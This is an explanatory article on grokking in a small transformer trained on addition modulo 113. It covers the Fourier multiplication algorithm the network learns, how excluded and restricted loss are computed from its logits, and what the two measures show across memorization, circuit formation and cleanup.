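# Excluded and restricted loss as progress measures for grokking in modular addition

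## The modular addition network and its key frequencies

Excluded loss and restricted loss are two measurements of a small neural network that learns to add numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For example, 70 + 50 is 120, so the answer is 7. The trained network computes its answers using waves at a handful of Fourier frequencies. Restricted loss is the network's error when its output keeps only those waves, and excluded loss is its error when those waves are removed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) devised both measures in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* to study grokking, in which a network generalizes to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

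The name "grokking" comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, who trained small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In their most extreme run, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the held-out examples right. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, so it could learn the structure of arithmetic only from which pairs went with which answers. That run had no weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights. Adding weight decay helped more than anything else they tried, and the network then needed less than half as much data as with most other interventions. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers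 laid out in a circle, which turned out to be a good clue to how such networks add.

### Hidden progress or a lucky find

During grokking, the loss on unseen examples (the test loss) stays high for thousands of steps and then collapses. The network may make no useful progress in between. *Grokking Grokking* (2022), a self-described speculative essay by Beren Millidge, starts from the fact that a large network can fit its training data in endlessly many ways. These solutions form a connected surface in the space of possible weights, and noise from stochastic gradient descent (training on small random batches) moves the weights around on it until the network "stumbles upon a region with much better generalization performance". But a pure random walk should eventually leave that region, and networks that have grokked rarely stop generalizing. *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) concedes this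 and adds a drift towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss and where Millidge expects solutions to generalize better.

The alternative is steady progress that the loss doesn't show. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) argued for this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, using a different task, sparse parity, in which a network must report the parity of a small hidden subset of random input bits. The training curves for this task also stay flat and then drop. If the network were guessing subsets at random, some runs would finish almost immediately, because a random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one. They saw no such early success in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches also followed similar curves, which is hard to explain if batch noise drives the search.

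Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as a quantity that can be calculated from the current weights and that predicts the time to successful convergence. One of theirs is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. Nanda and colleagues instead want a metric that comes before the abrupt change, varies more smoothly, and has a causal link to it. The causal requirement is demanding because many quantities drift during training, and a smooth curve that happens to bend before the jump does not explain it by itself. They give up on prediction, and say they cannot tell in advance when the jump will come. To establish a causal link, they reverse-engineered the trained network to find out how it adds.

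### The experiment

The main network is a transformer with a single layer. Its attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and the MLP, a block of simple units, then transforms that information. The input sequence consists of the tokens a, b and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the network outputs 113 logits, the raw scores for each possible answer c, which are then converted into probabilities. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one, so the input doesn't encode that 7 is closer to 8 than to 90. The network has 4 attention heads, embeddings (the internal vectors for the tokens) of 128 dimensions, and 512 MLP neurons with the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

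There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a very high weight decay of 1. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the full training set.

Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy did so only after about 10,000 epochs. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, plotted a saved run of the same setup from ARENA, a course in AI safety engineering. In that run, the training loss fell below one millionth just after epoch 1,000. The test loss began to fall shortly before epoch 10,000 and dropped below one millionth around epoch 14,000.

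Full-batch training is some evidence against Millidge's random-walk explanation, which relies on gradient noise. The network sees all its training pairs at every step, so its gradients have no sampling noise. Power and colleagues had also seen some generalization with full-batch training. The weights can still drift for other reasons, most obviously weight decay, so this evidence is not conclusive.

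### Frequencies on the numbers 0 to 112

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed on a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, like a clock face. At frequency 1, the number x sits at mark x. At frequency k, it sits k·x marks round, wrapping around as needed. At frequency 14, for example, 1 sits at mark 14, 2 at mark 28, and 8 at mark 112, one mark short of a full turn. The angle of x is w_k·x, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the pair cos(w_k x), sin(w_k x) gives its position on the circle. Plotted against x, the cosine is a wave that completes k full cycles over the 113 numbers. Adding 113 to x adds a whole number of turns and leaves the position unchanged, so working with angles handles "modulo 113" automatically.

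Frequencies above 56 add nothing new, because frequency 113 − k goes round the same circle as frequency k in the opposite direction. That leaves 56 cosines, 56 sines and a constant, a total of 113 functions, as many as there are numbers. Any list of 113 values, one for each number, can be written as a weighted sum of these functions in exactly one way, and the Fourier transform finds the weights. It loses no information, and Balcells describes it as a change of basis. A quantity that depends on both a and b, such as a neuron's activation, is a weighted sum of 12,769 products, each multiplying one of these functions of a by one of these functions of b.

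The Fourier basis is useful because it exposes structure. An arbitrary table of values has components at every frequency, so a table with components at only a few is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles, adds the angles, and checks each candidate answer against the total. They call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm. (Later work often calls it the "Clock", according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).)

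The network's computation starts in the embedding, which maps a to cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b likewise, for a few values of k. This step is easy because the inputs are one-hot, which makes the embedding a lookup table that can hold any value for each of the 113 possible inputs.

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two angles. Write θ for the angle of a, which is w_k·a, and φ for the angle of b, so that θ + φ is w_k(a+b), the angle of the sum. The addition formulas from school trigonometry give its cosine and sine:

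cos(θ + φ) = cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ · cos φ + cos θ · sin φ

The network must multiply a function of a by a function of b, which weighted sums alone cannot do. Attention provides one way to do this, because each head multiplies the content it carries by an attention weight. In this network, that weight is approximately one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b.

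Next comes a comparison with every candidate c:

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c)

For a given c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers, so this is a weighted sum of values the network already has. A single matrix, the neuron-logit map W_L, can compute this sum for all 113 candidates. It maps the activations of the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 logits.

Finally the same matrix adds up the frequencies, each with its own coefficient α_k:

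logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k·cos(w_k(a+b−c))

For 70 + 50 and the candidate answer 7, a+b−c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. For the candidate 15, a+b−c is 105, which is equivalent to −8 modulo 113, and the cosines have different values.

The network needs several frequencies because their cosines differ at wrong answers. Since 113 is prime, the cosine for any single frequency peaks only at the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At an error of 8, frequency 14 is 1/113 of a turn short of a full turn, so its cosine is still 0.998. Frequency 35 is almost exactly opposite, with a cosine of −0.990. The table gives the cosines for the network's five frequencies and their sum, assuming equal coefficients.

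| Error (a+b−c) | k=14 | k=35 | k=41 | k=42 | k=52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

An error of 16 in either direction is the worst case, and there frequency 52 does most of the work. (Nanda and colleagues print its value as −0.56, but 16 × 52 leaves a remainder of 41, and cos(2π·41/113) is −0.651.)

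Using several frequencies lets the network reach a low loss with smaller coefficients, which strong weight decay favors. By a rough calculation, a loss near 10⁻⁷, about what the trained network achieves, requires the right answer to have a lead of roughly 16 in the logits over its closest rivals. With frequency 14 alone, its lead over an answer that is off by 8 is 0.0015 times the coefficient, so the coefficient would have to exceed 10,000. With five equal frequencies, the smallest lead is 2.41 times the coefficient, so a coefficient of 7 is enough.

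### Evidence that the network works this way

The strongest evidence is at the output end, in the matrix W_L, which has one row for each of the 113 candidate answers and one column for each of the 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each column over the candidate answers c. This gives two directions in neuron space for every frequency, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Only the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 had directions of non-negligible size, and these five are the key frequencies. Rebuilding W_L from their ten directions alone leaves a residual under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. A sixth frequency appears in the embedding, but the later layers make no significant use of it.

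W_L leaves out one path, the skip connection around the MLP. Cutting this connection raises the loss from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 9.1·10⁻⁷ but doesn't change accuracy, so the omission seems harmless.

Nanda and colleagues projected the MLP activations onto each of the ten directions and compared the result with the cosine or sine of w_k(a+b) predicted by the algorithm. The predictions account for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The addition formula for the cosine also requires its two products to have equal and opposite weights, and the fitted weights for frequency 14 are close to this, at 44.6 and −43.6.

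Over all input pairs and candidate answers, the network produces 113³ logits, or about 1.44 million. A sum of five cosines of w_k(a+b−c), fitted to them with five adjustable coefficients, explains 95% of their variance.

The middle of the network is less clear. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance. The addition formulas require this form. The 44 neurons that belong to frequency 14 write almost exclusively to the cosine and sine of frequency 14 in the logits. But in *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of notes, an outside reader rightly doubts that the paper explains in detail how the neurons combine a and b. Of the four attention heads, one forms products at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52, while the other two mainly amplify the embedding. By elimination, the products for 14, 41 and 42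 must come from the ReLU neurons, where the evidence is a good polynomial fit rather than a derivation. This gap matters little for the two losses, because both operate on the logits, where the fit is tightest.

All of this evidence is about fit, and a description that fits well can miss what a network depends on. Nanda and colleagues therefore also ran ablations, deleting parts of the computation to see how performance changed. Removing the key frequencies from the logits destroyed performance.

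The five key frequencies are specific to one run. Four more networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and one of them used 2, 9, 19 and 31. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses simpler two-layer networks, explains the selection as a competition between frequencies inside each neuron, decided by their initial size and the alignment of their phases. Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the W_L of the finished network, so computing either loss for epoch 2,000 by their method requires completing the run first and then going back to a saved copy of the weights.

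## How to compute excluded and restricted loss

The first step is to find the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identify from the Fourier transform of the trained network's neuron-logit map W_L. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* describes a complex-number version, in which the real parts give the cosine direction for each frequency and the imaginary parts give the sine direction. A frequency is key if these directions have a non-trivial length.

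Nanda and colleagues give no numerical cut-off. One is hardly necessary for their main network, because everything outside the five key frequencies is close to zero. But when they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the matrices were no longer sparse and one network had nine key frequencies, so deciding what counts as non-trivial takes judgement.

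Balcells gets the same five frequencies from the neurons' activations. For each neuron, Balcells subtracts the average activation, takes a two-dimensional Fourier transform over a and b, sums the squared coefficients for each frequency, and assigns the neuron to the frequency with the largest sum. Every frequency with at least one neuron counts as key, so a single stray neuron could add a false key frequency. The code also checks frequencies only up to 55, so it always misses 56. Both flaws are harmless here, but anyone reusing the code on another network should fix them.

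### From logits to losses

The remaining steps are the same at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Run all 12,769 pairs through the network, including those it never trained on, and keep the 113 logits at the equals sign. Write L_c(a,b) for the logit of answer c on the pair (a,b). For a fixed c, this is a table of 113 × 113 numbers. The part of the table that follows a wave in a+b at frequency k is

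G_c,k(a,b) = (2/P²) · Σ L_c(a′,b′) · cos(w_k(a′+b′−a−b))

where P is 113, w_k is 2πk/113 as before, and the sum runs over all pairs a′, b′. This is the least-squares fit of such a wave to the table. The factor 2/P² appears because a squared cosine averages one half over the P² pairs. The sum has to cover the whole table even if the loss will cover only the training pairs, because waves of different frequencies are exactly uncorrelated only over the full set.

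G has the same value for all pairs with the same sum, so the formula is equivalent to averaging the scores of c over the 113 pairs that share each sum, then fitting a wave to the 113 averages. The lookup-table example below shows how this averaging affects restricted loss.

With m_c for the average of L_c over all pairs, the two sets of modified logits are:

restricted: m_c + Σ_k G_c,k(a,b)

excluded: L_c(a,b) − Σ_k G_c,k(a,b)

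Here k runs over the key frequencies only. Finally, the 113 modified logits are exponentiated, and each exponential is divided by their sum to give a probability. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over pairs.

This step needs 64-bit arithmetic. A loss of 2.4·10⁻⁷ means the right answer has a probability of about 0.99999976, and 32-bit numbers just above 1 are 1.2·10⁻⁷ apart, so a standard 32-bit calculation would round a loss of 10⁻⁹ to zero. Precision also matters during training, where Nanda and colleagues found that computing the loss less precisely rounded many gradients to zero and could cause "slingshots", a kind of training instability, in a one-layer network.

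### Choices that change the result

The formulas above keep or remove ten directions, a cosine and a sine of a+b for each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues are less consistent about the number. They define restricted loss by keeping the constant and 20 terms, which they say correspond to the cosines and sines of w_k(a+b). But 20 is the number of separate products, such as cos(w_k a)·cos(w_k b), four for each frequency. When they ablate the finished network, they keep 40 components, which matches the count if the cosines and sines of a alone and b alone are also included.

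| Kept for each frequency | Total for five frequencies | What else gets through |
|---|---|---|
| cosine and sine of a+b | 10 | nothing |
| all four products | 20 | waves in a−b |
| four products and four waves in a or b alone | 40 | waves in a−b, in a and in b |

The Fourier multiplication algorithm needs only the ten directions in a+b. Keeping the other directions when computing restricted loss leaves in more noise and memorized answers, while removing them when computing excluded loss takes out more of this material, which is unrelated to the algorithm.

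The main definition of excluded loss removes all five key frequencies together, and an appendix plots the effect of removing each one separately. The single-frequency version seems to be older. In a comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the write-up that preceded the paper, Nanda describes excluded loss as disabling one component of the generalizing algorithm. A footnote in the paper describes a variant that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. It computes excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the maximum, so it works at any checkpoint without waiting for the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say its curves are broadly similar but don't show them.

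Excluded loss uses only the training pairs. A network that has only memorized fails on unseen pairs no matter which directions are removed, so only the training pairs can show whether the removal affects its memorized answers. The original definition of restricted loss doesn't specify which pairs to use. With ten directions the choice hardly matters, for a reason explained with the code below.

Restricted loss also has to add back the constant m_c, the average score of answer c over all questions. Every wave averages to zero over the full table, so a sum of waves doesn't include this constant. Leaving it out changes the probabilities if some answers have higher averages than others. Excluded loss needs no such correction, because subtracting waves doesn't change the average.

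### The ARENA code

Balcells's notebook borrows heavily from ARENA's exercise on grokking, and Balcells credits most of the code for tracking training to Nanda. The notebook downloads snapshots of the network taken every 100 epochs. A helper called `get_metrics` loads each snapshot, applies a chosen measurement and stores the result.

The function `get_trig_sum_directions(k)` builds the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b) as two vectors of 12,769 entries, one for each pair. It assembles them from products of one-dimensional waves, using the numbering in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, in which the constant has index 0, the cosine of frequency k has index 2k−1, and the sine has index 2k. It then scales both vectors to unit length, because `project_onto_direction`, which computes the component of the logits along a vector, doesn't divide by the vector's length. Adding the outputs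 of `project_onto_direction` for the two vectors gives exactly G_c,k. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* points out that Nanda and colleagues also wrote out the waves explicitly in their own code instead of calling a library's Fourier transform.

For each key frequency, `excl_loss` subtracts that frequency's two components from the logits and computes the loss. It returns five losses, each with one frequency removed. To remove all five at once, one would subtract all ten components before computing the loss. The notebook's prose defines excluded loss over the entire dataset, but the code passes `mode='train'`, which restricts it to the training pairs and matches Nanda and colleagues' definition.

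The notebook computes restricted loss with `trig_loss`, which sums the ten projections and computes the loss with `bias_correction=True`. It also passes in the original logits, evidently to restore the constant. By default, `trig_loss` uses all pairs, and the notebook also runs it on the training pairs alone.

The restricted logits and the right answer both depend on a and b only through a+b, so a training pair and an unseen pair with the same sum always have the same restricted loss, whatever the network has learned. The two versions of trig loss are averages of this loss, so they can differ only because a random training set contains slightly more pairs for some sums than for others. Balcells finds that they coincide throughout training and concludes that the network uses these waves only for its general solution, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the match.

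### Results on finished networks

If the network computes its answers from the key frequencies, keeping only those frequencies should not hurt its performance, and removing them should make it perform very badly. The table lists the main tests.

| Test | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues: keep 40 components of the logits | 2.41·10⁻⁷ | 7.24·10⁻⁸ |
| Nanda and colleagues: replace the logits with five fitted cosines of w_k(a+b−c) | 2.4·10⁻⁷ | 4.7·10⁻⁸ |
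| Balcells: keep 10 directions and the constant | 2.02·10⁻⁷ | 1.05·10⁻⁹ |
| Nanda and colleagues, four other seeds: keep only the key frequencies | 2.05 to 2.33·10⁻⁷ | 5.5 to 6.2·10⁻⁸ |
| Nanda and colleagues, four other seeds: remove the key frequencies | 2.05 to 2.33·10⁻⁷ | 6.5 to 11 |

Deleting almost everything improves the loss in every case. What the deletion removes is, on balance, noise that slightly lowers the right answer's lead.

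The improvement is about threefold for Nanda and colleagues and 190-fold for Balcells. Both seem to have studied the same network, since the key frequencies match and both found 433 neurons that fit a single frequency well. The starting losses differ because Nanda and colleagues report the loss on unseen pairs and Balcells reports the loss on all pairs. The two starting losses are consistent if the training loss is about 1.1·10⁻⁷.

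However, the choice of pairs can't explain the gap after the ablation. Unseen pairs make up 70% of the total, so a loss of 7.24·10⁻⁸ on them would mean a loss of at least 5.1·10⁻⁸ over all pairs. The remaining explanation is the choice of components. Nanda and colleagues' 40 components include the waves in a, in b and in a−b, which the algorithm doesn't need, and they may not include the constant.

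However, a stricter restriction does not always give a lower loss. The five fitted cosines allow the network only five numbers, and their loss is about 45 times Balcells's. The fit leaves out the constants and any small departures from a clean cosine across the candidate answers, so some of what it leaves out apparently helps the network.

In the four other seeds (networks with different random starting weights), removing the key frequencies gives losses well above the chance loss of 4.73. The remaining logits could cause this even if they were random rather than systematically wrong. By a rough calculation, random logits with a standard deviation of 2 would already give a loss of about 6.5, because confident errors raise cross-entropy more than lucky guesses lower it. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in the main network's MLP activations, one step before the logits. Keeping only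 the ten directions of W_L in these activations halved the loss to 1.19·10⁻⁷, and removing those directions raised it to 5.27.

Removing only one frequency raises the loss far less. Nanda and colleagues report that removing any one of the five raises the loss significantly, and that removing any other frequency does no harm. Balcells ran a related test, restricting each neuron to its own frequency and removing one group of neurons at a time. The loss was 0.0002 without the neurons for frequency 14 and 0.024 without those for frequency 52, the most damaging case.

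The cosines explain why frequency 52 matters most. Without it, the other four cosines add up to 3.24 at an error of 16, compared with 4 for the right answer. With the coefficient of 7 estimated earlier, the right answer's logit is still 5.3 higher, so the loss is only about 0.01 and the network makes almost no mistakes. A small excluded loss for a single frequency is therefore poor evidence that a network isn't using the algorithm, and so is a small maximum over 56 frequencies.

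### A network that has only memorized

Nanda and colleagues expect excluded loss to spare memorized answers because a memorizing solution should be spread across the whole Fourier domain, so losing a few directions should barely affect it. We can check this by hand with an artificial lookup table that gives the right answer a logit of 20 on the training pairs, which are 30% of all pairs, and outputs 0 everywhere else. If the training pairs are spread evenly over the 113 possible sums, each sum has 0.3 × 113 = 33.9 training pairs.

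On a training pair, the right answer competes with 112 candidates at 0, so the loss is ln(1 + 112·e⁻²⁰), or 2.3·10⁻⁷. The table for answer c contains 33.9 entries of 20, all at pairs whose sum is c, and the formula for G gives

G_c,k(a,b) = (2 · 0.3 · 20 / 113) · cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = 0.106 · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Removing five frequencies lowers the right answer's logit by 5 × 0.106 = 0.53, to 19.47. The wrong answers' logits change by similarly small amounts, and the excluded loss is 4.0·10⁻⁷. In a network that consists only of the five cosines, removing them leaves every logit at 0, and the excluded loss is ln 113, or 4.73. The two networks perform equally well on the training pairs, but their excluded losses differ by a factor of more than ten million.

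The contrast between the lookup table and the other network depends on computing excluded loss on only the training pairs. Over all pairs, the lookup table's excluded loss would be 3.69, close to the other network's 4.73.

Restricted loss separates the two less clearly. The purely Fourier network keeps its original loss, as expected. For the lookup table, the restricted logits are 0.106 times the sum of the five cosines, which gives a loss of 4.21. This is below chance loss, and it is the same on unseen pairs, about which the lookup table has no information. The right answer also has the highest restricted logit on every pair, so accuracy computed from these logits would be 100%.

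This happens because the projection pools scores across pairs with the same sum. The lookup table has stored the answer 7 for about 34 of the pairs that add up to 7, and pooling gives some of their score to the other 79, which are not in the table. With all 56 frequencies kept, the projection would be a plain average over pairs with the same sum. The right answer would then score 6 for every pair, and the restricted loss would be only 0.25, even though the table itself does not generalize.

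A real memorizing network is messier than this. In another comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda guesses that memorization is more like fitting "a messed up curve" to the training data than storing examples one by one. Such a network would also give arbitrary scores to unseen pairs, which could push its restricted loss above chance. But memorization alone could also produce a restricted loss half a unit below chance, so a dip of that size early in training doesn't establish that the network has begun to add.

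## What the two losses show during training

The main network's excluded loss starts to rise around epoch 1,400, while its test loss shows no progress towards generalizing until about epoch 9,400. Nanda and colleagues use this curve and several others to divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. A circuit here is a set of weights that together carry out one algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues also plot two measures that are simpler than the losses. The first is the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns nearly everything. They apply it to the sizes of the Fourier components in the embedding and in W_L, so it rises as a few frequencies come to dominate. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which frequencies those will be. The second is the sum of the squared weights,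 which weight decay pushes down.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
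| Sum of squared weights | high by the end | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

### From memorization to cleanup

During memorization, the excluded loss falls together with the training loss. The network can still answer the training pairs without the five key frequencies, so it must be fitting those pairs by other means. The restricted loss stays high because the key frequencies can't yet produce the answers by themselves. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network isn't using these frequencies yet. However, Balcells found that two of them already appear as small peaks in the embedding by epoch 200.

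In circuit formation, the excluded loss rises while the training loss stays flat. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the full network keeps answering the training pairs equally well but loses the ability to answer them without the key frequencies. The rising excluded loss counts as progress, although a rising loss usually means that a network is getting worse, because it shows that the network's answers have come to depend on the frequencies that the final algorithm uses.

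Other measurements are consistent with this. All five key frequencies are visible in the embedding by epoch 7,000 and are its major peaks by epoch 9,000. Balcells also found that waves in a+b explain the logits before they explain the neurons. Balcells reports Nanda's conjecture that circuits develop in reverse order, because a good output matrix can extract something useful even from random activations, but good activations get almost no training signal through a random output matrix.

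The test loss falls only during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute the drop to weight decay, which removes what is left of the memorized solution once the Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights. They argue that these remnants had interfered with the network's answers on unseen pairs. Accuracy measured with the key frequencies alone improves before the full network's test accuracy does, which supports this explanation.

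Balcells measured the size of the effect by dividing the test loss by the restricted loss. The test loss is four to five orders of magnitude larger during grokking and about 230 times larger afterwards.

An invented example shows how leftovers can produce such ratios. Suppose that on an unseen pair the key frequencies give the right answer a lead of 10 over one wrong answer, and the leftovers add 15 to the wrong one. Counting only these two candidates, the loss is about 5. If the leftovers shrink to 5, the right answer leads by 5 and the loss falls to 0.007. The restricted loss is computed without the leftovers, so it stays at 0.000045. Shrinking the leftovers threefold cuts the ratio from about 110,000 to about 150, which is how a gradual cleanup can look very abrupt in the test loss.

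### Other seeds, depths and amounts of data

The four other seeds also finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but they formed their circuits and grokked at different times. Nanda and colleagues plot restricted loss and the Gini coefficient for these seeds, and the curves have much the same shape as in the main run. They don't plot excluded loss for these seeds, so the main evidence that it rises early comes from fewer runs.

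One of those runs used a two-layer transformer, and its excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before grokking. Slingshots, the training instability mentioned earlier, make the two-layer runs harder to interpret. The similarity across depths fits Manir and Rupa's (2026) finding, summarized in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), that regularization and optimization matter more for grokking than architecture does.

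Without weight decay, the network never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit never formed, which is plausible. But a network that hasn't grokked has no key frequencies to remove, and they don't say which frequencies they removed instead. Removing irrelevant ones would also keep excluded loss flat. The network might also have grokked with longer training, since the most extreme run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay.

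Weaker weight decay slows grokking. Dropout can replace weight decay, and all three seeds grokked at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. Nanda and colleagues also tried a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, but it did not produce grokking at any of three strengths. They suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs it spread out.

The amount of training data determines whether generalization is delayed. With 30% to 50% of the pairs, the network groks. With 60% or more, it generalizes immediately, although it still learns the Fourier multiplication algorithm. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97 because larger fractions also remove the delay there.

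The number of training examples seems to matter more than the percentage of pairs used. For modulus 401, 30% of the pairs is about 48,000 examples, and the network generalized at once. For modulus 53, it is only about 840, and the network generalized only after Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. Both results make sense if memorization needs larger weights with every added example, while the Fourier algorithm needs the same weights for any number of examples.

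### Memorization weakens before cleanup

The excluded loss rises before cleanup, which shows that the network starts to lose its memorized solution while it is still building the circuit. The names of the phases suggest instead that it builds the circuit first and removes the memorized solution afterward. Calculating the excluded loss subtracts the whole key-frequency part of the logits, however large that part has grown, so the circuit's growth in those directions cannot change the loss. If the memorized solution had stayed intact while the circuit formed, the excluded loss would have stayed low until cleanup.

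Excluded loss rises throughout circuit formation, so the logits left after removing the key frequencies fit the training pairs less and less well. The obvious explanation is that the memorized answers are fading, which would mean that cleanup begins at about epoch 1,400. By epoch 9,400, the remaining logits help little on the training pairs but still add enough error on unseen pairs to keep the test loss high.

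Besides memorization, the remainder contains by-products of the new circuit, such as waves in a alone or in a−b, which may add noise. If memorization only faded, the excluded loss would rise no higher than chance. The four other seeds end well above chance, so noise probably accounts for part of the rise. But to explain all of it, noise would have to overwhelm memorized answers that were still intact, which is hard to reconcile with the steady fall in the squared weights.

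A reader of Nanda's original write-up on the Alignment Forum asked how such a trade could get started. Strengthening a weak circuit adds weight, so weight decay should oppose it unless the network can weaken its memorized answers at the same time. But then the training loss should rise, because the new circuit is still too weak to replace them. Nanda replied that the network probably does strengthen the circuit and weaken the memorized answers at once. He called this very surprising and cited the excluded loss as evidence, but had not investigated enough to be confident. The subtraction argument supports the claim that the remainder weakens, but doesn't show that the network moves weight from one solution to the other.

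The new circuit can replace memorization gradually because logits add. If the correct answer's logit needs a lead of 16, memorization can supply 15 and the circuit 1. It is harder to tell whether such a mixture reduces the weight norm.

### Competition between the two circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. They argue that grokking happens when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. They built a toy model in which two lookup tables compete and gradient descent sets the strength of each. When the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell after a delay. When they made that table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no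 delay.

In the toy model, a circuit that adds w to the right answer's logit needs weights of norm P·w^(1/κ), where P is the norm needed to add one unit and κ roughly corresponds to the number of layers. Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2 and made P twice as large for memorization as for the generalizing circuit. If the two squared norms add, their sum is smallest for a given logit when the generalizing circuit supplies eight ninths of it and memorization supplies one ninth. The generalizing circuit's first small contribution adds almost nothing to that sum, so the shift away from memorization can begin while the generalizing circuit is still weak.

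This works only for κ below 2. Above 2, the first contribution from a new circuit requires more weight than it saves. A real transformer passes its signal through more than two weight matrices, which suggests a higher κ, but it also starts with random weights that may already contain a rough version of the circuit. So we can't tell from the theory alone whether mixtures are stable.

Varma and colleagues trained 200 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They used between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, a range in which they expected the memorizing and generalizing circuits to be about equally efficient. At least six transformers ended with middling test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

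"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" predicted that a network that had learned from all the pairs could "ungrok", or lose its test accuracy, if training continued on a small enough subset. In the experiments, test accuracy fell to nearly zero below a certain subset size, and this size was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts both results. Memorizing fewer pairs requires a smaller weight norm, while the strength of weight decay affects how fast the network switches circuits but not which circuit needs the smaller norm. This is better evidence for competition between the circuits than the original curves, because the predictions were made before the experiments and could have been wrong.

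For one ordinary grokking run, they estimated how much each circuit contributed to the right answer's logit. The generalizing circuit's contribution overtook the memorizing circuit's by about epoch 1,500. The test loss began to fall at epoch 3,500, and the memorizing circuit's contribution was close to zero by epoch 4,000, but the model didn't generalize well until epoch 6,000. They attribute the later improvement to the removal of wrong memorized scores on unseen pairs. The excluded loss also suggests that memorization stops helping on the training pairs before it stops hurting on the others.

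The estimate is biased, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, so the dates are approximate. They count everything that follows a cosine of w_k(a+b−c), at any of the 56 frequencies, as generalizing and everything else as memorizing. The lookup table from the previous section only memorizes, yet this method would count about 6 of its 20 logit units as generalizing.

### A directed drift, with an uncertain cause

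These results rule out Millidge's original explanation of grokking as a pure random walk. In the main run, the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss falls for thousands of epochs before the test loss moves. Chance may still matter at the start of training. Nanda and colleagues think that training mostly amplifies circuit fragments already in the initial weights, but a network could also form such fragments by chance within its first few hundred steps. The two losses can't distinguish these cases, because neither can detect the circuit until it affects the logits.

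A walk with a steady drift would also produce gradual curves, so the cause can't be identified from smoothness alone. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, after memorization, training approximately minimizes the size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. This is a drift in a definite direction, and simulations based on the approximation reproduce delayed generalization in modular addition.

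*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) connects this drift to the length of the delay, which grows linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the memorizing and generalizing norms. The relationship holds for both modular addition and multiplication. One would expect a logarithm if the weights shrink by a constant percentage per step.

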